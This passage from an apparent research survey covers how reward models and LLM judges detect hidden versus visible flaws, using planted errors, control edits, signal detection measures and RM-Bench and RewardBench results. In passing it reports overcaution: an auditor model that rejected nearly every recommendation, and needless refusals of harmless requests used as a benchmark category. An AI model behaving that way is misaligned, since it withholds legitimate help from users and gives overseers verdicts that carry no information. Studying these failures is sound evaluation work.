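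Edits that fail to create a real flaw can bias a comparison of visible and hidden flaws. Suppose a reward model subtracts one point for every real flaw, visible or hidden. If only 59.4% of the hidden "flaws" are real, the average drop for them will be about 0.59 points. The average drop for visible flaws will stay near one point, because a broken table or an unfinished sentence is almost always a real flaw. The model will then seem to penalise visible flaws more, even though it treats both kinds alike.

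Removing every mutant that the evaluator misses would be just as misleading, because many of those flaws are real. Kiele and colleagues reviewed 65 program mutants that had passed an extended set of tests and found 49 genuine faults, 9 equivalent mutants and 7 cases where the task description was too vague to decide. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult class-diagram mutants and confirmed 69, while the other 10 did little damage. Someone who doesn't know the reward should therefore decide whether each flaw is real.

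Whether an edit counts as a control or a flaw also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. *SANE*, a system by Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) that generates tests for language-model judges, takes this into account. A formatting change should not affect a score for faithfulness to a source, but it may rightly affect a score for professionalism.

*SANE* checks whether each test case's planned change and expected effect fit what the scorer measures, whether the edit made that change, and whether the expected effect applies to the particular text. Only 57% of candidate cases passed all three checks. About 81% of the plans passed the first check, and the edit succeeded in about 71% of the cases based on those plans. Nearly all the cases that passed the first two checks also passed the third. A majority of three GPT-5.2 votes decided each check, so these rates depend on how well that model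 recognises a valid test.

For a general reward model, the first question becomes whether informed people would prefer the original answer. They would prefer an answer with the right paracetamol limit to one with the wrong limit, but they might not care whether an answer uses bullet points.

### Measuring visibility and severity separately

Researchers often assign a level of subtlety without measuring it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted errors at three levels, "subtle", "clear" and "blatant", and called the scale severity, although the names describe how easy an error is to notice. It also warns that the same level may not mean the same difficulty across error types. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the model that planted each error rate how hard a general reader would find it to spot. This rating is a prediction by a model that already knows where the error is.

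A flaw's visibility can be measured directly with readers who don't know about it. Each reader gets one version of an answer and one minute to mark anything that seems wrong. Visibility is the share of readers who mark the flaw. If 10 out of 50 readers mark the 6 g limit, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. Other readers should get the control version. If 4 out of 50 mark the correct "4 grams", the error accounts for only about 12 percentage points.

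Each reader should see only one version of an answer, because comparing two versions can reveal the flaw. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed a judge each original next to its corrupted copy, the judge preferred the original in 96.6–99.4% of cases, depending on the type of corruption. The two texts were almost identical, so the judge could find the altered passage by comparing them. Like a reward model, a reader who gets only one version scores it without seeing the other.

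For code, tests can be used instead of readers to measure how subtle a flaw is. Kiele and colleagues asked language models to plant faults that would pass a program's basic tests, then ran a much larger set of tests that the models had not seen. They measured subtlety by the share of those tests that caught the fault, with a lower share meaning a subtler fault. The median share was roughly 10–30% when the models could see the basic tests. This measure depends on the tests, since manual review found 49 genuine faults that the tests had all missed.

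A language model can also act as the reader. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors planted in scientific papers, removes errors that a model can find with a simple prompt. For errors written by GPT-5, this step removed more than any other step. Such a filter is cheap to run, but it is risky in a study of reward models. A reward model built on a similar language model may have the same gaps in its knowledge, so the filter would keep the errors that the reward model cannot recognise. A small penalty for hidden errors would then result from how the errors were selected. Using human readers avoids this problem, and using a filter from an unrelated family of models reduces it.

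Different raters should score severity, and they should know where the flaw is and what the correct text says. They should judge what would happen to someone who followed the answer without noticing the flaw. Otherwise, they may rate the broken-off paracetamol answer as less harmful because a reader would see the problem and look up the limit. Visibility would then influence the severity rating, and flaws with equal ratings would no longer be equally harmful.

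### Judges that complain about everything

A judge that lists faults can match a planted flaw by chance. If it makes ten complaints and each independently has a 10% chance of matching the flaw, at least one will match about 65% of the time.

Delcourt and colleagues found signs of this problem. GPT-5 mini killed 86.6% of the mutants, almost as many as GPT-5.3 Codex, which killed 87.1%. But on ten undamaged diagrams, annotators judged only 35.5% of GPT-5 mini's complaints valid, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3 Codex's. The validity figures are uncertain because the annotators initially agreed on only 65% of the complaints.

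Deciding whether a complaint matches the planted flaw introduces further errors. Delcourt and colleagues used a program that compares the meaning of two sentences, and on a hand-labelled sample 86% of the matches it reported were right. *ProReviewer* (2026), which presents a system for reviewing scientific papers, used a language model for the same purpose and reports that false matches occur when a complaint is about the altered claim but doesn't identify the error in it. For example, a judge might say "the dosage advice needs more detail" without recognizing that 6 g is too much.

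*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses a stricter rule. Its judges see each step with a planted flaw and, separately, the same step without it. A catch counts only if the judge objects to the flawed version and not the clean one. One panel of judges flagged steps with conceptual errors no more often than the same steps without them, so its objections were not evidence that it had detected the errors.

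Reward models can lower the score for any unusual wording, even when the facts are correct. Control edits, which change the wording but not the meaning, reveal this. If "4 grams" lowers the reward as much as "6 g" does, the reward model is responding to the edit and not to the overdose.

### Planted errors and natural ones

A planted error may also be easier to detect than one a language model makes by itself. In the factuality part of *RewardBench 2*, reward models had more difficulty with natural errors than with errors a model was instructed to make. To build the test, the researchers had GPT-4o label answers to real users' questions as accurate or inaccurate, and grouped them into sets of one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed.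 The published test has 475 questions.

To compare the two kinds of error, they built versions of the test with only natural errors, only induced errors, or both. The published test uses both, partly because natural errors alone would have left too few questions.

One of the test's sample answers contains an error that was meant to be subtle but may be easy to spot. It claims that Test cricket has a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes, which even a reader who knows nothing about cricket might doubt.

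Natural errors can also be more consistent with the rest of the answer. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) write that a model answering questions from a database seldom invents a number. More often, it picks the wrong column or definition and then calculates correctly, so the whole answer supports the false result. In their example, a query counts the sites in one state and returns 2 instead of 213 because staff had stopped filling in the location column years earlier.

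Venkat and Anjali also planted failures in correct answers to test whether each of the system's checks caught the kind of failure it was built for. A check can pass this test and still miss kinds of real errors that nobody planted.

A reward model probably penalizes a planted hidden error more than a natural one of the same severity. This difference is smaller for visible flaws, because a sentence that a researcher cuts off looks the same as one that a language model failed to finish. If a reward model penalizes planted visible flaws more than planted hidden ones, the gap is therefore likely to be at least as large for natural flaws. If it penalizes both equally, it may still penalize natural hidden errors less than natural visible ones.

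The size of this bias is hard to estimate from *RewardBench 2*. Models make natural errors more often on difficult questions, so the natural version may have been harder partly because of its topics. The test also includes only errors that GPT-4o and Claude recognised, which excludes the hardest ones to spot. Comparisons between reward models are more reliable, because their scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. Planted errors can therefore show fairly well which of two reward models detects factual errors better, even if they make both look too good.

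Researchers can make planted errors more realistic by imitating natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared its artificial multiplication errors with the mistakes a model made in 100 solutions, and found that the artificial errors covered nearly all of the natural ones. Training on the artificial errors still failed to teach models to correct themselves, so a model may treat planted and natural errors differently even when they match closely. A close match is also much harder to check for medical or historical claims, where the possible mistakes cannot be listed.

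### Errors that experts have marked

The alternative is to collect flawed answers and have experts mark the errors. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), does this for medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each long solution was correct or marked its specific errors. For some of the datasets, the researchers prompted models to introduce flaws, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. The collection concentrates on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong. It is therefore well suited to testing whether evaluators find serious hidden errors, but it has few harmless ones for comparison.

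*JuICE* (2026) comes closer to separating visibility from severity. Native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in language models' answers and rated how critical each error was. Two people read each answer independently, then checked each other's marks and those of two language models. An error entered the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed. The number of readers who marked an error before this check roughly measures its visibility, but two readers per answer are too few for a reliable estimate.

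Experts miss errors too. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined a set of summaries that people had already annotated. A language model suggested further errors and expert annotators reviewed them, raising the total from 1,627 to 2,131. Under the old annotations, an evaluator's correct flag on any of the 504 missing errors would have counted as a false alarm. The errors that annotators overlook are also likely to be the least visible, so the original set would have made hidden errors seem rarer than they are.

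The main drawback of using natural errors to measure reward drops is that they come without a copy of the same answer without the error. An expert can make one by correcting the marked error and changing nothing else. The drop is then the corrected answer's reward minus the original's, and any error the expert missed is in both versions. This reverses the usual order of mutation testing and costs more per pair, but even a small set of corrected answers would show how much the planted errors in a larger set overstate the penalty.

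## Measuring detection separately from strictness

Counting how many flaws an evaluator flags in matched sets of flawed answers can mislead, because an evaluator that objects to every answer has a hit rate of 100% without detecting anything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that when people check AI-assisted work, a test that scores only hits rewards them for being suspicious.

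Signal detection theory separately measures how well an evaluator distinguishes flawed answers from sound ones and how readily it objects. Problems with detection and problems with strictness need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) gives the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because they become less willing to reject an item, so a remedy for declining eyesight or attention would fail.

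### Two distributions and a threshold

Suppose an evaluator gives each answer a number that measures the evidence that something is wrong. Sound answers get different numbers, since some contain clumsy phrasing or surprising but true claims. Flawed answers get higher numbers on average, but the two distributions overlap. The evaluator objects whenever the number is above a threshold t.

We set the scale so that the average for sound answers is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, and we assume that both distributions are bell-shaped (normal) and equally wide. The average for flawed answers is then d′ ("d prime"), the evaluator's sensitivity. If d′ is 0, the evaluator can't tell flawed answers from sound ones.

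Nobody can observe the evidence inside a human reader, but two observable rates are enough to work out d′. The hit rate H is the share of flawed answers above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of sound answers above it. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(10%) = −1.28. For the two distributions just described,

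z(FA) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA).

The criterion, c, is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two averages, which lies at d′/2:

c = t − d′/2 = −½(z(H) + z(FA)).

A negative c means that the evaluator objects on little evidence, and a positive c means that it requires a lot.

Suppose an evaluator catches 95% of conspicuous flaws and 40% of subtle errors, and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers. Its developer then makes it stricter, and it catches 60% of the subtle errors but wrongly flags 22% of sound answers.

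| Evaluator and type of flaw | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, conspicuous flaws | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| Original, subtle errors | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Stricter, subtle errors | 60% | 22% | 1.03 | 0.26 |

The original evaluator is far better at detecting conspicuous flaws than subtle errors, and strictness can't explain the difference, because the false-alarm rate is the same for both. The stricter version flags more passages and catches 50% more subtle errors, but its d′ for them is still about 1.03, so it is no better at telling a subtle error from a sound passage.

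On a test with equal numbers of sound answers and subtle errors, the original evaluator is right 65% of the time and the stricter one 69%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the stricter one had become better at detecting errors. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate has the same problem, because the difference also rises, from 30 to 38 points.

Language models can differ in this way. Dong, Hu and colleagues studied how models decide whether to use an external tool (*Sensitivity or Criterion?*, 2026). On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b seldom called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have, so the two models needed opposite corrections.

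Dong and colleagues also changed the criterion on purpose, by nudging the internal activations of four models towards acting and then training each model to imitate its own nudged copy. The criterion moved towards acting on every outside benchmark they scored, while the models' ability to distinguish the two kinds of case stayed practically the same on the five benchmarks where they could measure it. Balanced accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant to act, and fell or barely changed where it had been too ready. Training a judge to be "more critical" could likewise raise or lower its accuracy without affecting what it can detect.

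### Why the criterion differs between visible and hidden flaws

The original evaluator applies the same threshold to every answer. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, that threshold is 1.28 units above the average sound answer. The difference between its criterion values in the table, −0.18 for conspicuous flaws and 0.77 for subtle errors, therefore doesn't mean that it is strict about conspicuous flaws and lenient about subtle errors.

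The midpoint from which c is measured differs between the two kinds of error. For conspicuous flaws, the midpoint is 2.93/2 = 1.46, so the threshold is 0.18 below it. For subtle errors, the midpoint is 1.03/2 = 0.51, so the threshold is 0.77 above it. Subtle errors therefore produce a higher c than conspicuous flaws even if the evaluator applies the same threshold to both.

Researchers should use the false-alarm rate, or t itself, to compare strictness across types of flaw. The criterion is more useful for comparing two versions of an evaluator on the same flaws.

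An evaluator that runs separate checks can have a different threshold for each. A judge with one rubric item for formatting and another for facts may flag formatting on slight evidence and facts only on very strong evidence. Each check therefore needs its own false-alarm rate, measured with control edits that change the formatting or the factual wording without doing harm. If the formatting check produced most of the false alarms, a single pooled rate would make it look better at detection than it is and make the factual check look worse.

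### The ROC curve and paired comparisons

Moving the threshold trades misses for false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. These are some of the points on the curves for the invented evaluator:

| Sound answers wrongly flagged | Conspicuous flaws caught | Subtle errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 10% |
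| 5% | 90% | 27% |
| 10% | 95% | 40% |
| 22% | 98% | 60% |
| 50% | over 99% | 85% |

To catch 95% of subtle errors, the evaluator would also have to flag 73% of sound answers. The best row depends on how common errors are and how harmful it is to miss one, but the gap between the columns remains in every row.

The area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen flawed answer shows more evidence of a flaw than a randomly chosen sound one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. If the two distributions are normal and equally wide, the area is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the normal curve back into a share. This gives 98% for the conspicuous flaws and 77% for the subtle errors.

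The same formula converts results from paired comparisons, in which the evaluator sees a sound and a flawed answer and has to pick the sound one. No threshold is involved, because the evaluator only has to decide which answer looks worse. Turning the formula round gives

d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct).

If a reward model correctly ranks 95% of pairs with conspicuous flaws and 75% of pairs with subtle errors, its d′ values are 2.33 and 0.95. The same gain in accuracy adds more to d′ when accuracy is already high. A rise from 75% to 80% adds 0.24, but one from 94% to 99% adds 1.09.

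The conversion assumes that the evidence in the two answers varies independently. This is a poor assumption when one answer is a near-copy of the other, because odd phrasing in both cancels out. The conversion would give Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge, which saw each original beside its corrupted copy, a d′ of at least 2.58, but the judge's d′ for a single answer might be much lower.

### Hit rates of 0 or 100%

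If an evaluator catches all 20 conspicuous flaws in a test, H is 100%, z(H) is infinite and so is d′. Its true hit rate is probably just below 100%, but the test was too small to include a miss. The log-linear correction, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, adds half a case to the count and one to the total:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (flawed answers + 1),

and likewise for false alarms. Its advocates recommend applying it to every evaluator in a comparison, including those without extreme rates.

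The correction makes d′ finite, but it doesn't supply the missing information. With 20 hits out of 20 and 2 false alarms out of 20, the corrected d′ is 3.16. With 200 hits out of 200 and 20 false alarms out of 200, it is 4.08, although the observed rates are the same. An evaluator's d′ for conspicuous flaws may therefore depend mostly on how many the researcher tested. Less obvious visible flaws, such as one misaligned row instead of a wholly broken table, give a more informative estimate because the evaluator will miss some of them.

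### When an error is either recognized or missed

Hidden errors may not fit the bell curves, because the evidence may be strong for some errors and absent for the rest. Panadol went on sale in 1956, for example, and a network can detect that 1965 is wrong only if it has learned the date. The earlier calculation about labellers also assumed all-or-nothing detection, since each labeller either noticed a flaw or guessed.

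Suppose an evaluator recognizes a third of subtle errors with certainty and flags the rest as often as it flags sound answers. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it catches 1/3 + 2/3 × 10% = 40% of the errors, the same as the evaluator in the worked example. If it becomes stricter and its false-alarm rate rises to 22%, its hit rate rises only to 48%, not the 60% that a constant d′ would give. Its calculated d′ falls from 1.03 to 0.72 even though it recognizes the same errors as before.

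A single pair of rates can't distinguish these two evaluators. A researcher needs hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds, and can get them by having a judge rate each answer from, say, 1 to 10. Each threshold on that scale gives one point on the ROC curve.

The assumption of equal widths is also doubtful. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three language models answer factual questions and used the probability each model assigned to its answer as the evidence. The evidence was more spread out for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature. Cacioli studied models' confidence in their own answers rather than planted flaws, but the result is a reason to report the area under the measured ROC curve alongside d′.

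### An overseer that rejected nearly everything

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Accuracy* how much a hit rate can leave out. They had five language models audit restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria, such as price, food and service. Each restaurant either met all the criteria or violated exactly one, and when it violated one, a customer review on display revealed the violation. The researchers varied the explanation of how an assistant had chosen the restaurant, from none to a detailed one stating that the violated criterion had been verified.

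The five auditor models together caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations whichever account they read, and they named the right criterion in 98% of those catches. But when the reviews didn't identify the restaurant they described, detailed accounts made some models reject more good recommendations. In the worst case, qwen3-next-80b's false-alarm rate rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most detailed one. Its hit rate was nearly perfect, but because it rejected almost every recommendation, its verdict gave a user almost no information.

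Much of the problem came from the missing labels, since adding the restaurant's name to each review lowered the 96% to 65%. The effect varied widely between models. The false-alarm rates of two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

For the five models together, accuracy without labels fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most detailed one, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68 and c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models became more suspicious but no worse at detecting errors. The fall in c is clear, but the hit rates are too close to 100% to establish that d′ did not fall. The models missed about four of 285 bad recommendations with no account and none with the most detailed one. If they had also missed four with the most detailed account, d′ would have been about 1.9.

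The figures for qwen3-next-80b are even harder to reconcile with a constant d′. Its published criterion and false-alarm rates imply that d′ fell from about 2.2 to about 0.7. Its true sensitivity could have stayed the same only if its hit rate was so close to 100% that 57 trials couldn't reveal the difference. Nearly all the catches named the right criterion, so it's probable that the models still found the violations and that qwen3-next-80b's accept-or-reject verdict stopped reflecting what it had found. The evidence against every bad recommendation was visible, so the experiment can't show what happens with hidden errors.

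### Objections for the wrong reason

A hit is also weaker evidence of detection if the evaluator objects to something other than the flaw. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studied answers that cite a document after a newer one has replaced it. This is a typical subtle error because the quotation may be accurate, and the only mistake is relying on a document that is no longer current. The judges had to list their objections and choose a reason for each.

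In a case study of Indian rules on rooftop solar power, the judges could read both the old clause and its replacement. Qwen 2.5 14B objected to 62% of the answers that cited the old clause, and Gemma 4 26B to 76%. When Shah and colleagues counted only objections that the clause was no longer in force, the rates fell to 33% for Qwen and 24% for Gemma.

There is serious reason to doubt these figures because the answer key, which an AI system drafted, failed the researchers' own checks. Human reviewers reached a different outcome in 18 of 60 candidate cases, and the researchers dropped those 18. The reviewers also judged only 57% of a sample of the supposedly correct answers to be correct. Some objections for the "wrong" reason may therefore have identified real faults. Shah and colleagues present the case study as descriptive only.

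Their main study used 48 replaced internet standards, for which the publisher's index provides the correct answers. When judges could see both documents, requiring the right reason removed at most one hit out of 48 for any judge, but it did affect false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of 48 answers that correctly cited the new standard, but none of those objections was that the standard was out of date. Its d′ is 1.3 if any objection counts and about 3.5 if only objections about the document's status count, though the second figure depends on the correction for a false alarm rate of zero.

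Researchers should apply the same rule to hits and false alarms. In the solar case study, the planned analysis required the right reason for a hit but counted an objection for any reason as a false alarm. It compared Gemma, which could consult a record of amendments, with a simple program that looked up each clause in the same record. Gemma scored 45 points lower on hit rate minus false-alarm rate. When Shah and colleagues counted only false alarms about whether a clause was valid for the case, the gap shrank to 6 points.

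Sound answers that share a surface cue with the flawed ones can expose an evaluator that relies on that cue. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of 48 answers that cited the same old standard for a date when it was still in force. It objected to old documents without comparing dates, and its d′ was about zero. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced the false alarms to 5 of 48 while catches stayed at about 43, which raised d′ to 2.4. Sensitivity improved, because a change in strictness would have lowered both rates.

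Detection can depend as much on the material an evaluator receives as on the evaluator itself. Given only the two documents, Gemini caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When Shah and colleagues added a record that wrongly listed the old documents as still in force, Gemini caught 1 of the 24. With a warning that the record was incomplete, it caught 22, but it also wrongly flagged 6 of 48 older standards that later documents had updated but not replaced. A hit rate for hidden errors therefore needs a description of what the evaluator could consult.

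### The standardised reward drop

A reward model outputs only a score, so it has no threshold for flagging a flaw. Raw drops in reward are also hard to compare across models, because one model's rewards may span 2 points and another's 20. Control edits change only the wording, so the size of the reward change they cause provides a common unit.

Let s be the standard deviation of the reward drops from all the control edits. For each flawed answer,

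standardised reward drop = (drop from the flaw − drop from its control edit) / s.

The average of this quantity is the reward model's d′ for that type of flaw if drops from flaws vary about as much as drops from control edits. A researcher can avoid this assumption by calculating the area under the ROC curve, which is the share of all flaw–control combinations in which the flaw lowers the reward more.

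The invented drops from the paracetamol example show how this works. Suppose they are averages over many answers and s is 0.4. The last column uses a threshold that would flag 10% of control edits.

| Flaw | Adjusted reward drop | Standardised reward drop | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 0.8 | 2.00 | 76% |
| Broken-off sentence | 2.5 | 6.25 | almost 100% |
| Wrong year | 0.1 | 0.25 | 15% |
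| Wrong dose limit | 0.3 | 0.75 | 30% |

Using one value of s for every flaw is right for comparing penalties because it keeps them in proportion, but it can misstate how well the reward model detects each flaw. A harmless deletion of five words may change the reward much more than a harmless replacement of one. If the control deletions had a standard deviation of 1.0, the broken-off sentence would have a d′ of 2.5 instead of 6.25, and the share flagged would be 89%. The right s for measuring detection of a flaw therefore comes from that flaw's own control edits.

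The most informative comparison is still between hidden flaws that do serious harm and visible flaws that do little. In the example, the standardised difference is 0.75 − 2.00 = −1.25. The results should also include the raw difference of −0.5, because training uses raw rewards. Under a Bradley–Terry model, this raw difference predicts a 62% preference for the answer with the wrong dose.

The margin of error has to reflect the number of questions, not the number of edited answers. Versions of one answer share most of their text, so their score drops tend to be large or small together. If ten questions have 20 flawed versions each, and drops from the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 drops determine the average only about as precisely as 19 independent ones. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 judgments but only 19 tasks, so they calculated their margins of error by task.

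The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. With 200 questions, a program draws 200 of them at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every flawed version and control edit that belongs to each question drawn. It recalculates s and the difference between hidden-serious and visible-harmless flaws, and repeats the procedure 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If the interval for the difference lies entirely below zero, the reward model penalizes the harmless visible flaws more than the serious hidden ones, at least for questions and flaws like those in the test.

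A flaw can stand out clearly from control edits and still have little effect on which answer a system chooses, because answers to the same question usually differ by much more than one edit. Suppose the rewards of sound answers to a question have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the wrong dose lowers the reward by 0.3, a random sound answer outscores a random dangerous one only 58% of the time. A random sound answer outscores one with the typing error, which lowers the reward by 0.8, 71% of the time.

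## Results for reward models trained on preferences

Most of the evidence on how preference-trained reward models treat hidden errors comes from RM-Bench, the 2024 benchmark that supplied the Schrödinger's cat example, or from later studies that reuse its answers. Reward models from 2024 did badly on it, and the best later ones do far better. But RM-Bench tests whether attractive style makes up for an error, so a reward model can do well on it and still punish visible flaws more than hidden ones.

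### How RM-Bench separates errors from style

Earlier benchmarks usually paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model. A reward model could pick the right answer based on the strong model's style, without detecting any error. Liu and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to write both answers in about four-fifths of their pairs.

| Area | Pairs | Where the wrong answer comes from |
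|---|---|---|
| Chat | 183 or 129 | GPT-4o plants a factual error in a correct answer |
| Mathematics | 529 | GPT-4o solves the problem several times and gets it wrong at least once |
| Code | 228 | The same, with unit tests deciding which answers are wrong |
| Safety | 441 | A needless refusal of a harmless request, or dangerous help from an uncensored model |

Annotators checked that the correct answers in the chat pairs were correct and that the planted errors were real. The paper's text gives 183 chat pairs, but its statistics table lists 129, and later papers such as *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) repeat the lower number. The published results fit 183. One model's chat score is 79.96%, which equals 439 correct choices out of 549, or three comparisons for each of 183 questions. With 129 questions there would be 387 comparisons, and no whole number of correct choices out of 387 gives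 that percentage.

Every answer has a short version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. GPT-4o made the plain version by removing the formatting and the short version by summarising. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per question.

| | Wrong answer is short | Wrong answer is detailed | Wrong answer is detailed and formatted |
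|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer is short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer is detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer is detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is how often the correct answer gets the higher reward when both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy measures this when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy measures it when the wrong answer does.

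### The results in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The top model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B from Skywork AI, chose the correct answer 70.1% of the time overall, where guessing gives 50%. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, by far the largest model, reached 69.5%. The Skywork model's hard accuracy, which is its accuracy when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, was only 46.6%. It was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

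The three accuracies also allow a rough estimate of how the penalty for an error compares with the bonus for style. Suppose the correct answer leads by e because of the error, gains or loses b because of style, and is subject to normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then, with z as in the previous section,

z(easy) = e + b, z(normal) = e, z(hard) = e − b.

The style bonus b is half the difference between z(easy) and z(hard). The last three rows below are for 13-billion-parameter Tülu models trained on public preference data.

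| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Error penalty e | Style bonus b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Tülu, Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 0.11 | 1.07 |
| Tülu, HH-RLHF pairs | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Tülu, HH-RLHF pairs, DPO | 53.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% | 0.33 | −0.21 |

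For the Skywork model, the bonus for style was about as large as the penalty for an error, which is why its hard accuracy was close to 50%. The estimates are rough because they pool four very different areas. In chat alone, the bonus was larger than the penalty (1.02 against 0.84).

Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote for one of two chatbots' answers. The reward model trained on those votes had a style bonus about ten times as large as its error penalty. This result would be expected if voters seldom noticed errors and chose by appearance, but it doesn't show how they actually chose.

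The two models in the last rows were trained on data from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, but by different methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on the preference pairs without a separate scorer, and an answer's reward is how much more probable the trained model makes it than a reference model does. The two models penalized errors about equally but scored style in opposite ways, with the DPO model giving plainer answers higher rewards.

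A later experiment in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) separates the two effects more directly. Applying a debiasing method to a reward model raised its hard accuracy from 42.4% to 52.6%, lowered its easy accuracy from 87.6% to 82.0%, and barely changed its normal accuracy (70.6% to 71.2%). By the formula above, the style bonus fell from 0.67 to 0.42, while the error penalty stayed near 0.55. Hard accuracy can therefore rise because the style bonus shrinks, without any improvement in detecting errors.

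### How much of the gap has closed

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) appears to report the highest scores published so far. It presents eight reward models with at most 8 billion parameters each, trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had screened. One experimental version, called 40M, was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Error penalty e | Style bonus b |
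|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.87 | 0.23 |

The 40M version gets 88% fewer pairs wrong than the best model of 2024, on both the normal and the hard pairs. Its error penalty is nearly three times as large, and its style bonus is about a third as large. Its accuracy is 3.4 points lower on hard pairs than on normal ones, compared with 28.1 points lower for the 2024 model.

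The gain on RewardBench 2, whose factual errors are partly natural, is smaller. Accuracy on its factual questions rose from 69.9% for the 2024 Skywork model to 87.9% for the 40M version, which closes 60% of the gap to 100%. The overall score rose from 73.1% to 86.5%, which closes half the gap. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that the ordinary V2-Llama-3.1-8B still led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in March 2026, with 84.1%. A newer system, *Skill-RM* (2026), scores 85.0% on RewardBench 2 and 91.5% on RM-Bench, but it uses a general language model as the grader.

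Small differences between scores from different papers mean little, because the same model can score differently in each. The reward model internlm2-20b-reward has a hard accuracy of 50.7% in the original RM-Bench results and 62.8% in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* comparison.

Better labels explain part of the improvement. In one experiment, the Skywork researchers started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks and added labels collected in three ways. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average by 0.4 points. Giving annotators notes on what to look for increased the gain to 1.1 points, and also letting them use search engines and language models increased it to 3.2 points. This fits the earlier calculation that a reward model penalizes errors more when annotators notice more of them, though the average covers much besides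 factual errors.

The underlying language model matters too. The smallest V2 model was trained on the same 26 million pairs as the others, yet its error penalty and style bonus are close to those of the 2024 leader. A small network may contain too little factual knowledge to detect many of the errors. A developer who picks a small reward model in 2026 to save money may therefore get roughly the same behaviour as from the 2024 leader.

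The gains also shrink on long answers. *Long-form RewardBench* includes pairs of mathematical solutions, one right and one wrong, that average about 6,000 tokens (word pieces). The longest versions in RM-Bench's mathematics set average 720. V2-Llama-3.1-8B picks the right solution 71.7% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Most reward models that output only a number score around 70%, while the best language model that writes out its judgement reaches 90.2%.

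### What RM-Bench leaves out

The hard pairs in RM-Bench test whether a reward model scores a short correct answer above an elaborate wrong one, but shortness isn't a flaw. Except for the needless refusals, none of the benchmark's pairs is built around a conspicuous flaw such as a garbled sentence or a broken table, so the results can't show how much a reward model lowers its score for one.

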